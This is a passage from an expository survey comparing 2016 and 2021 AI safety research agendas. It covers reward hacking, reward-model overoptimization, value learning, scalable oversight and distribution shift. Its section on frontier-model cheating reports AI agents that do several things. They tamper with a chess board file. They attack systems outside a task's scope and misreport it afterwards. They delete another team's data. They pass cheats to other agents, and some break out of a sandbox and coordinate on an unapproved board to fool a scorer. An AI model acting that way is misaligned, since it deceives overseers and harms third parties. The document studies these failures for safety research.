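| Goodhart's law | A measure that normally goes with success stops doing so under strong optimization | A robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| Feedback loops | Part of the objective reinforces itself | A system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular |
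| Environmental embedding | Some physical device has to compute the reward, and the agent can tamper with it | A board-game agent interferes with the sensor that counts the score |

Goodhart's law comes from economics and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Amodei and colleagues thought that tampering with the reward itself, often called wireheading, was especially hard to prevent. They were most worried about cases where a person supplies the reward, since the agent could then gain by coercing or harming that person.

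In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues called the problem proxy gaming, meaning that optimizers and adversaries can game proxies, the measurable stand-ins for things people value. Many of their examples don't involve machines. A governor of Delhi is said to have offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Some students take easier courses to protect their grade averages, and some academics chase citations even when this leads to less useful research.

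### The boat race

The literature uses one agent as an example of both reward hacking and proxy gaming. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), which Amodei wrote with Jack Clark six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", describes an RL agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

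In the terms used in 2016, the boat's behavior is mainly an example of Goodhart's law, because scoring points correlated with racing well only as long as players were trying to finish. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same boat as an example of proxy gaming by an RL agent, where the score is the proxy and the training algorithm is the optimizer. The earlier explanation still accounts for the agent's behavior, so the change of name from "reward hacking" to "proxy gaming" didn't change the core of the concept.

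DeepMind (2020), which used a third name, specification gaming, gave a more exact diagnosis. The targets act as a shaping reward, which gives points along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward would assign a value to each position on the course, add points for every rise in that value and subtract points for every fall. A boat that returned to its starting point would gain nothing overall, so circling would be pointless. CoastRunners instead gave points for the targets on every lap and never subtracted any.

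The two terms differ slightly in scope. "Reward hacking" includes cases where an agent rewrites its own score, even if the scoring rule was perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss such tampering under Proxy Gaming, which concerns the gap between the proxy and what people want.

### Selecting on an imperfect score

A small calculation shows when that gap only wastes effort and when it does harm. Suppose a developer has 100 options, such as draft answers to a question, and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the option's true value plus a random error. The true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

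The proxy scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and a standard deviation of about 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score is about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. To find its true value, the developer can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for errors of this kind. With both means at zero, it is

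expected true value = proxy score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The fraction is one half here, so the winner's true value is about 1.8. That is well below its measured score of 3.5, and also below the 2.5 that the developer would get by seeing the true values directly. But a random pick would be worth 0 on average, so selection still helps. With errors like these it always helps, and more options make the winner better.

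A 101st option might exploit a bug in the scoring program and get a proxy score of 10 despite a true value of −5. A developer who picks at random will rarely choose it, so it lowers the average result by only about 0.05, but one who picks the highest score will choose it every time and get −5.

The developer usually doesn't know whether such an option is present. Suppose instead that one in a thousand possible answers exploits the bug, and the developer samples some number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

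| Answers sampled | Average proxy score, no bug | Average true value, no bug | Average proxy score, with bug | Average true value, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |

With the bug, the true value rises and then collapses, while the proxy score climbs faster than it does without the bug and so doesn't reveal the collapse. Light testing would probably miss the problem, since ten samples give almost the same result with or without the bug.

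Two of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggested can be tried on the case with 101 options. One is to cap the reward. If the developer treats all scores above 3 as equal to 3 and breaks ties at random, the answer that triggers the bug is still chosen about half the time, because few honest answers reach the cap. Combining several rewards works better. If the bug affects only one scoring program, a second program would rate that answer at around −5, and taking the lower of the two scores would rule it out. Amodei and colleagues noted that this fails for any behaviour that every program scores too highly.

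In 2022, *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* defined a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Such a proxy would be safe however hard a system optimized it. When an agent may choose any policy, including random mixtures of others, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Other unhackable proxies exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from. This suggests that limiting what an agent can do may be more practical than perfecting the proxy.

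### Rewards that have to withstand an optimizer

For many tasks, developers have no formula for scoring outputs, so they train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. They then train another model to score well on it. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the reward model to an image classifier under attack from someone searching for pictures it gets wrong. Training has a similar effect without any malice, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model overrates. They concluded that a reward model must be robust against the model trained to maximize its score, and that researchers should regularly test it for loopholes.

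Amodei and colleagues had already given this warning in 2016, and OpenAI's post on the boat race also warned of regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal. The 2016 paper's remedies included training reward functions to resist adversarial inputs, but Amodei and colleagues thought this would address only a subset of reward hacking. The 2021 paper makes such resistance one of its two main remedies, along with monitoring.

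The 2016 caution still seems right. The CoastRunners score was an exact formula that worked as the game's programmers intended, not a learned reward that an agent could fool, so adversarial robustness would not have made the boat complete the course.

The argument is stronger for learned rewards. Hendrycks and a co-author argued in a later post that if a proxy for human values becomes hard enough to game, the optimizer may have to pursue the values themselves. They also listed objections. Most robustness research concerns particular distortions of images, and little of it seems to carry over to text. Training for robustness also greatly reduces a vision model's accuracy on ordinary images. A more basic objection is that if the proxy and the optimizer are both intelligent, they might collude, and the proxy would then not resist the optimizer at all.

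Work on language models provided evidence that learned rewards become unreliable when optimized too heavily. In the 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei and Christiano, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. People liked the summaries better after light optimization against the reward model, but liked them less after heavy optimization, even though the predicted scores kept improving. Eventually the reward model's preferences ran opposite to people's.

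Paying people for enough judgements to measure this curve closely would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models, using both RL and best-of-n sampling (picking the best of 100 drafts, for example), and checked the results with the gold model.

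They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have shifted from those of the original model. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score for best-of-n sampling follows

gold score = d × (α − βd)

α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects how quickly the damage builds up. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. For RL, log d replaces the last d in the formula, so the curve falls more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 samples.

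If the small models' errors had been ordinary random noise, as in the first half of the calculation above, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. It fell instead, so Gao and colleagues inferred that either the errors had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was at work. The fall fits the comparison of an optimizer to an attacker but does not prove it. Their gold standard was also a model and could have had faults of its own.

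Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, though reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Surprisingly, the larger of two language models did not exploit its reward model more than the smaller one, and their gold scores peaked after nearly the same amount of optimization. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization even in methods that drop the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula for RL fitted those results as well.

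Even a perfect prediction of human approval would be a proxy, because people approve of what looks good to them. A convincing falsehood can therefore earn as much approval as the truth. Hendrycks and colleagues single out this vulnerability to deception. Amodei and colleagues had worried about a system that coerces the person who supplies its reward, but a system that writes persuasive text can more easily deceive that person. The remedies proposed in 2021 come from monitoring and include detectors for deceptive or unexpected behaviour and training for honesty.

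### Learning what people value

In 2016, researchers judged a system by whether it did what its designer intended, and treated whether the designer had intended the right thing as a separate question. Hendrycks and colleagues did not assume that designers would have good intentions. They noted that companies will choose the goals of many future systems, and that some companies have deceived customers or cut corners on safety. Even honest designers tend to choose goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks and viewing time, over wellbeing, which is harder to measure.

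Value learning is the attempt to build better approximations of human values. The 2021 paper proposes models of what people find pleasant, models with legal knowledge, and models that can recognise when a moral question is contentious. Hendrycks and his co-author later explained why they preferred this to learning people's preferences about tasks, such as which of two book summaries a person likes better. They expected wellbeing and impartiality to remain relevant if the world changed greatly. They also pointed out that people prefer smarter models, so training on task preferences improves models' capabilities as well as their behaviour.

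The main early test was ETHICS, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The benchmark has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model judges whether a person in a short story did something clearly wrong. In the utilitarian part, it ranks situations by how pleasant they are. For justice, duty and virtue, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly, so guessing averages about 24% across the benchmark.

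The best model trained for the task averaged about 71% on the ordinary test and about 48% on a harder test of examples that earlier models tended to get wrong. GPT-3, which saw only a few worked examples, averaged about 39% on the ordinary test. By 2020, language models had therefore learned a good deal about moral judgement, but they did not apply it reliably.

A model that can predict moral judgements may not act on them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to behave well. Translating values into action is therefore a separate problem. It is difficult partly because wellbeing is hard to optimize, even for a system designed to do so. Present pleasures often reduce later wellbeing, and people quickly get used to improvements. An agent would therefore have to plan over long periods, which makes it slow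 to test.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tried to connect judgement with action in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, published in 2021. They took 25 text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "open door", and labelled the morally significant actions in each game's code. An agent that simply pursues points in such games will steal or hurt people when that pays. The researchers gave it an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. If the conscience rated an action as probably immoral, the agent used

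adjusted value of action = estimated value of action − large fixed penalty

Agents with the conscience behaved less immorally and made about as much progress in the games. This partly answers the objection, since a model's moral judgement changed how an agent acted. But the judgement came from a separate model that overruled the agent, and the agent's own goal was still to score points. The conscience is also a learned proxy, so a stronger agent might learn to phrase bad actions in ways the conscience fails to detect.

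A system can also go wrong when it breaks a large objective into smaller ones. Its components start to optimize the smaller objectives, which can end up directing the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues call these intrasystem goals. Large organisations have the same problem, as when a purchasing department meets its target for cheap parts while the company's products fall apart. The 2021 paper has no separate heading for intrasystem goals and discusses them with the problem of translating values into action. In the boat race, the agent pursued its written objective, but a system with intrasystem goals may pursue something else even when its written objective is sound.

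Value clarification deals with the possibility that people's present values are mistaken or incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues ask, for instance, how society should respond if many people spend most of their time talking with bots. Such questions may expose faults in an objective long after a system has learned it, so the paper proposes systems that help with moral philosophy. A first step would be to score highly in a philosophy olympiad. Later systems might predict which papers will influence philosophers, or work out what people would endorse after careful reflection.

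This problem had received the least research of all the value problems. Hendrycks and his co-author described current research on it in one word, "Nothing". They also listed reasons not to work on it, including that moral philosophy may make no progress, that general intelligence may bring philosophical skill anyway, and that nobody would trust a moral discovery made by a machine. Another critic might say that ethics is too unsettled to leave to a machine, which should follow people's preferences instead. Researchers would then have to measure those preferences, which brings back the problems with proxies.

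### Cheating by frontier models

Reward hacking became a practical concern again when developers began using RL to train large language models. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers encountered it when using RL for complex tasks such as writing software. Researchers now also use the term for models that cheat on a task after training, when they receive no reward and have only an instruction and perhaps an automatic check to pass.

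A test by Palisade Research resembles the board-game example from 2016. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that the researchers told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. Because the models could not win fairly, these figures are weak evidence of how often they would cheat on ordinary work. They do show that tampering, which the 2021 paper left out of its account of proxy gaming, was among the better predictions of 2016.

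Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that all five models examined sometimes went outside the rules, by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not part of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* put GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. In the worst episode, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems.

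AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. This is the strongest evidence for the old objection to ETHICS that a model that can identify a rule may still break it.

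Gray Swan, a security company, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's rates with rates that the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
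| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread among Google's models alone supports AISI's view that training matters. Small differences near the top mean less, since *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test also covers behavior outside the 2016 meaning of reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which Amodei and colleagues would probably have called a side effect.

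Cheating in training may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Eastmoney mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%, although all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure. The effect depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through RL on a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. They suspected that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. In further tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily.

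Agents can pick up cheating from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

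Something similar had already happened outside such experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

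## Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as the problem of training an agent well when its designers can thoroughly judge only a few of its attempts. A person who studied every attempt closely would catch most reward hacking and many side effects, but training can involve millions of attempts.

For the office-cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. The robot needs feedback far more often than the user could do such an inspection, so its designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Both signals miss problems the inspection would find, such as a cracked vase or rubbish under the rug.

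The same shortage of attention affects safe exploration. A robot could ask a person to approve every risky experiment, but it might need too many approvals, or need them faster than anyone can judge the risk.

### Learning from a few rewards

The main proposal in 2016 was semi-supervised RL. The agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts, or episodes, but researchers still judge it on all of them. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a very easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes. If the agent plays 1,000 episodes, one version of the method goes like this:

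1. The agent records what it observed and did in every episode, and sees the reward for 100 of them.
2. A model learns from those 100 episodes to predict the reward from the observations.
3. The model estimates the reward for the other 900, and the training procedure gives less weight to estimates that are uncertain.
4. The agent adjusts its behaviour using both the real and the estimated rewards, then plays again.

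An agent that ignored the 900 unlabelled episodes would learn very slowly. The test is whether a better method can learn almost as fast as an agent that sees all 1,000 rewards. The unlabelled episodes help even if the agent doesn't estimate their rewards, because they show how the pole responds to each push.

In the active version, the agent chooses which rewards to see. Amodei and colleagues thought this could work well in Atari games, where an agent might infer the scoring rules by asking about the few moments when an enemy ship blows up. They also suggested a harder version in which the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one.

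The agent has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the one that is hard to obtain, and when they stop predicting it. A cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt is even easier to check and still a useful guide. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's answer no longer predicts the result of the inspection. A robot trained on inspection results therefore has a reason to keep the easier signals informative, and perhaps to be open about what it has done. This argument assumes that the inspection is reliable.

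Amodei and colleagues also described distant supervision, in which people give rough information about many decisions at once instead of judging each one. For example, they might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or write rules that each produce many unreliable labels. This is harder to apply to agents, because an agent's behaviour affects what data it receives next.

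In hierarchical RL, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as "clean the kitchen", and delegates them to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Each sub-agent earns an artificial reward for completing its part, so the sub-agents receive plenty of feedback even though people need to judge only the overall result. According to a footnote, sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goal. The 2021 paper discussed this difficulty under the name "intrasystem goals".

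### Making human judgement go further

The first major advance came in 2017, from a group that included two of the 2016 authors, Christiano and Amodei. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. A reward model then learned to explain the choices. If a and b are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, then

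probability that a person prefers clip A = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If two clips have the same total predicted reward, the model gives a 50% probability that a person will prefer clip A. The probability rises to about 73% if clip A's total is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The agent learns from the predicted rewards by ordinary RL, while people compare clips of its latest behaviour. The researchers chose pairs of clips on which several versions of the reward model disagreed, a form of the active learning proposed in 2016.

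People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward function would be hard to write by hand.

The method needs fewer human judgements but does not improve them. In another of OpenAI's tests, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons by the same viewers would have reinforced this behaviour. Researchers therefore looked for ways to help people judge behaviour they could not assess unaided.

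*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level has 100,000 claims, far too many for a person to check. In a debate, the opponent attacks the claim it considers weakest at each level, so the person judges only five claims. This helps only if defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

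In the original debate experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a dishonest one took turns choosing them. The result was encouraging, but the debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can misrepresent facts.

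In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues set out in a 2018 research agenda, AI assistants help people evaluate another system's work. To evaluate a long novel written by a new system, for example, a person might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. People would first train these assistants on their easier tasks, using comparisons like those above. The new system could later help people evaluate something harder still. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this delegates part of the judgement to learned evaluators, whereas in a debate the person has to weigh the competing explanations. A mistake in an early assistant could therefore affect every later stage.

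OpenAI tried a related approach on whole books in September 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a model summarise short sections of a book, then summarise the summaries until one remained. People could judge each summary by reading only the text it was based on, so they could give feedback without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of the books. However, a judge who sees only the section summaries cannot tell if one of them left out a crucial event.

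### What the 2021 paper kept

The 2021 paper has no heading for oversight but still covers parts of it. Under Proxy Gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest systems that verify hard-to-check statements, an examination of claims that are convincing but false, and an "adversarial truth-finding process", for which they cite the 2018 debate paper. Under Monitoring, they include the problem of making models' outputs honest.

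Monitoring and oversight both involve checking a model, but for different purposes. Oversight in the 2016 sense uses a person's or program's judgements of the model's behaviour as a training signal. Monitoring, in the 2021 paper, looks for hazards and helps operators decide when to trust a system or step in. A detector that alerts an operator to a false statement is a monitor. If developers use the detector's output as a reward, it becomes part of oversight, and the model may learn to write falsehoods that the detector misses.

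Later researchers have separated the two less sharply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much scalable oversight research produces training signals, but that once a model is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer.

### Why oversight lost its heading

Hendrycks and colleagues did not explain the omission, so any account of their motives is an inference. They certainly knew the research, since they cited both the debate paper and Leike and colleagues' agenda, and one of them, Schulman, worked at OpenAI. They said they focused on cases where greater capabilities could be expected to reduce safety, or where the problem would otherwise become harder during the decade. Oversight seems to qualify, because supervising a model becomes harder as its work outgrows what people can check.

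The 2021 paper may have left scalable oversight to companies. OpenAI and DeepMind had produced all the main advances since 2016, and Hendrycks and a co-author later wrote that the paper was for an academic audience. But academics were not the only ones working on adversarial robustness either, and the paper gave that topic a heading despite scoring it as one of the most heavily researched at leading conferences.

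The problem may also have looked unsuitable for academic laboratories, because by 2021 the leading experiments needed large language models and many paid judges. That would be a reason to rate oversight as difficult, but difficulty did not keep other problems off the list. Value Clarification had a heading despite receiving the lowest score for tractability. Academic laboratories could also have started with smaller experiments, for example the pole-balancing test from 2016, which needs neither a large model nor a human judge.

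The omission may also reflect an objection to the research itself. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that training language models on human feedback also makes them more capable, because people prefer smarter models. They wanted safety researchers to avoid such gains, or at least to show that safety had improved by more. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had counted gains in capability in favour of semi-supervised RL, which they expected to be useful for RL whatever it did for safety. The objection fits the omission well, but it was published months after the list, and Hendrycks was the only one of the list's four authors who wrote it. Another, Schulman, worked for a company that was developing these feedback methods.

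The simplest explanation for the lack of a scalable oversight category in the 2021 agenda is that the two papers divide the subject differently. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has a separate category for objectives that take too much time or money to evaluate often. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) instead treats a bad training signal as an imperfect proxy, and checking a model's claims as a defence against gaming that proxy. This explains where the remaining parts of oversight appear in the 2021 paper, but not why the paper omits the problem of training a system with as few human judgements as possible.

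### Supervising a more capable model

The term returned to prominence with *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares their definition with the one from 2016. The 2016 definition concerned limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues focused on supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Giving an overseer unlimited time could solve the first problem without solving the second.

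"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (2022) used "sandwiching", an experimental design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get good answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers show whether they succeeded. In two question-answering tasks, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. This showed that researchers could study scalable oversight before models surpassed the experts. However, the participants only answered questions and did not produce rewards to train a model.

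Experiments on debate multiplied over the next few years. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the answer to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline without debate. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that, in several experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many errors by obscuring relevant evidence that an opposing debater could have pointed out.

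A judge who has not read a story lacks information but may reason as well as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a test closer to the problem of an overseer who is less expert than the system being overseen. Human participants and weaker language models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required specialist knowledge. The researchers recorded each judge's view before and after the debate to avoid crediting the debate with what the judge already knew.

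| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics they saw debated | 41.3% | 57.61% | 0.028 |
| Related subtopics | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 |

The first gain is substantial, and chance alone would seldom produce one so large. The percentages could be 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, which suggests a small sample. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but a p-value of 1.0 is no evidence of that. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, but judges overall were still wrong about two times in five, which makes their decisions a poor basis for a reward. The weaker language models did worse as judges. In most settings debate gave them no comparable benefit, and in some it reduced their accuracy.

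That result matters because a fully scalable scheme would probably use models as overseers too. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied chains of supervision, in which a model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees one stronger still. They used four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured differences in ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means the weaker player wins about one game in eleven. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes their further finding that success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

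That 2026 paper also returns to the original purpose of oversight by having a weak judge use debate to label rewards for a stronger model. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. This is needed because human labels are expensive and often predate the behaviour being judged, while a model can exploit weaknesses in machine labels. The researchers found that debate helped.

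Some researchers doubt that debaters should have fixed sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts with difficult questions on which two expert models already disagree. It compares an ordinary debate with a procedure in which the experts try to settle the disagreement together while a weaker judge consults them. Neither model has to defend an answer it would not have given. But the collaborative procedure removes the opponent whose job is to expose a lie, so it looks riskier if the experts might collude.

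Others have tried to prove that a protocol works. Earlier proofs for debate assumed that an efficient algorithm does the checking with only a few human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes a fallible person the checker. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates were at most 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 30% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 0.2% of the time. But real rounds are unlikely to be independent, because a person who misunderstands a subject tends to repeat the same mistake.

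For long tasks, developers can also reward individual steps of a model's work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that this has worked best in mathematics, where steps often have checkable answers, and that open-ended work by agents often lacks them. It describes the evidence as too limited to rank step-by-step rewards, debate and recursive reward modelling for agents in commercial use.

Learning from human comparisons has become a standard part of training language models, but the more ambitious protocols have not. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also identifies no research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that AI systems produce when doing AI research. Human time is scarce in this setting, as it was in the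 cleaning robot example.

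## Distributional shift, rare events and attackers

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model given data unlike its training data to often perform well anyway, and to detect when it was performing badly, ideally so that it could act cautiously or request human help. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail at both, transcribing noisy recordings badly and often assigning high confidence to the errors.

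That confidence can be more dangerous than the mistake. If a diagnostic model reports low confidence in its reading of a scan, the hospital can pass the scan to a doctor, but nobody may check a wrong diagnosis given with near certainty. An agent running a power grid might confidently misjudge how much electricity a region needs and overload the grid.

Hendrycks and colleagues list the first requirement, performing well on unfamiliar data, under robustness, as part of Black Swans and Tail Risks. They list the second, knowing when a model is performing badly, under monitoring, as anomaly detection and calibration. The division makes sense because a model can meet the second requirement without the first. Amodei and colleagues noted that it might be possible to estimate how often a model will be wrong on completely unfamiliar data, even if it has no hope of answering correctly.

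### Reweighting the training data

Let p₀ be the distribution of the training data and p* the distribution the model meets in use. Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its correct label. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

Developers can then correct for the shift by importance weighting. They count each training example more heavily if it is more common in use than in training:

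weight of x = p*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of roads, and snow appears in 1% of them but will appear in 50% of the images a car's camera records in use. Each of the 10 snowy photographs gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, and each of the other 990 gets 0.5 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.505, so the snowy photographs carry half the total weight.

This gives the right balance, but the result depends on very few images. If the developer uses the weighted photographs to estimate the model's accuracy, one extra mistake on a snowy image lowers the estimate by 5 percentage points, and one on a clear image lowers it by only 0.05. Statisticians summarise the loss of information as an effective sample size:

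(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 1,000² ÷ (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.505²) ≈ 40

The estimate is therefore about as uncertain as one based on 40 equally weighted photographs. If there were no snowy photographs, there would be nothing to reweight. Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance of these estimates is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close.

They also pointed out that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without correct labels from the new setting, which developers usually lack. The assumption can easily be false. During an epidemic, for example, a cough and fever may point to a different illness than they did the year before, and a model that relies on the old connection would fail without warning.

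"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested training on several distributions at once, in the hope that a model that works on all of them will also work on a new one. One of its authors had found that this helped in speech recognition.

### Accuracy in new hospitals and on new cameras

Researchers had often studied shift with artificial changes, such as recoloured digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead collected ten datasets from real applications. Five test the model in a new setting, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. One, on toxic comments, includes every group in the training data but scores the model on the group where it does worst. The other four combine both kinds of test. The table gives results for six of the ten datasets as percentages, but the measures differ between tasks.

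| Task | Source of the shift | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue samples | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst result among demographic groups mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
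| Predict ratings from product reviews | New reviewers, near the bottom of the range | 71.9 | 53.8 |
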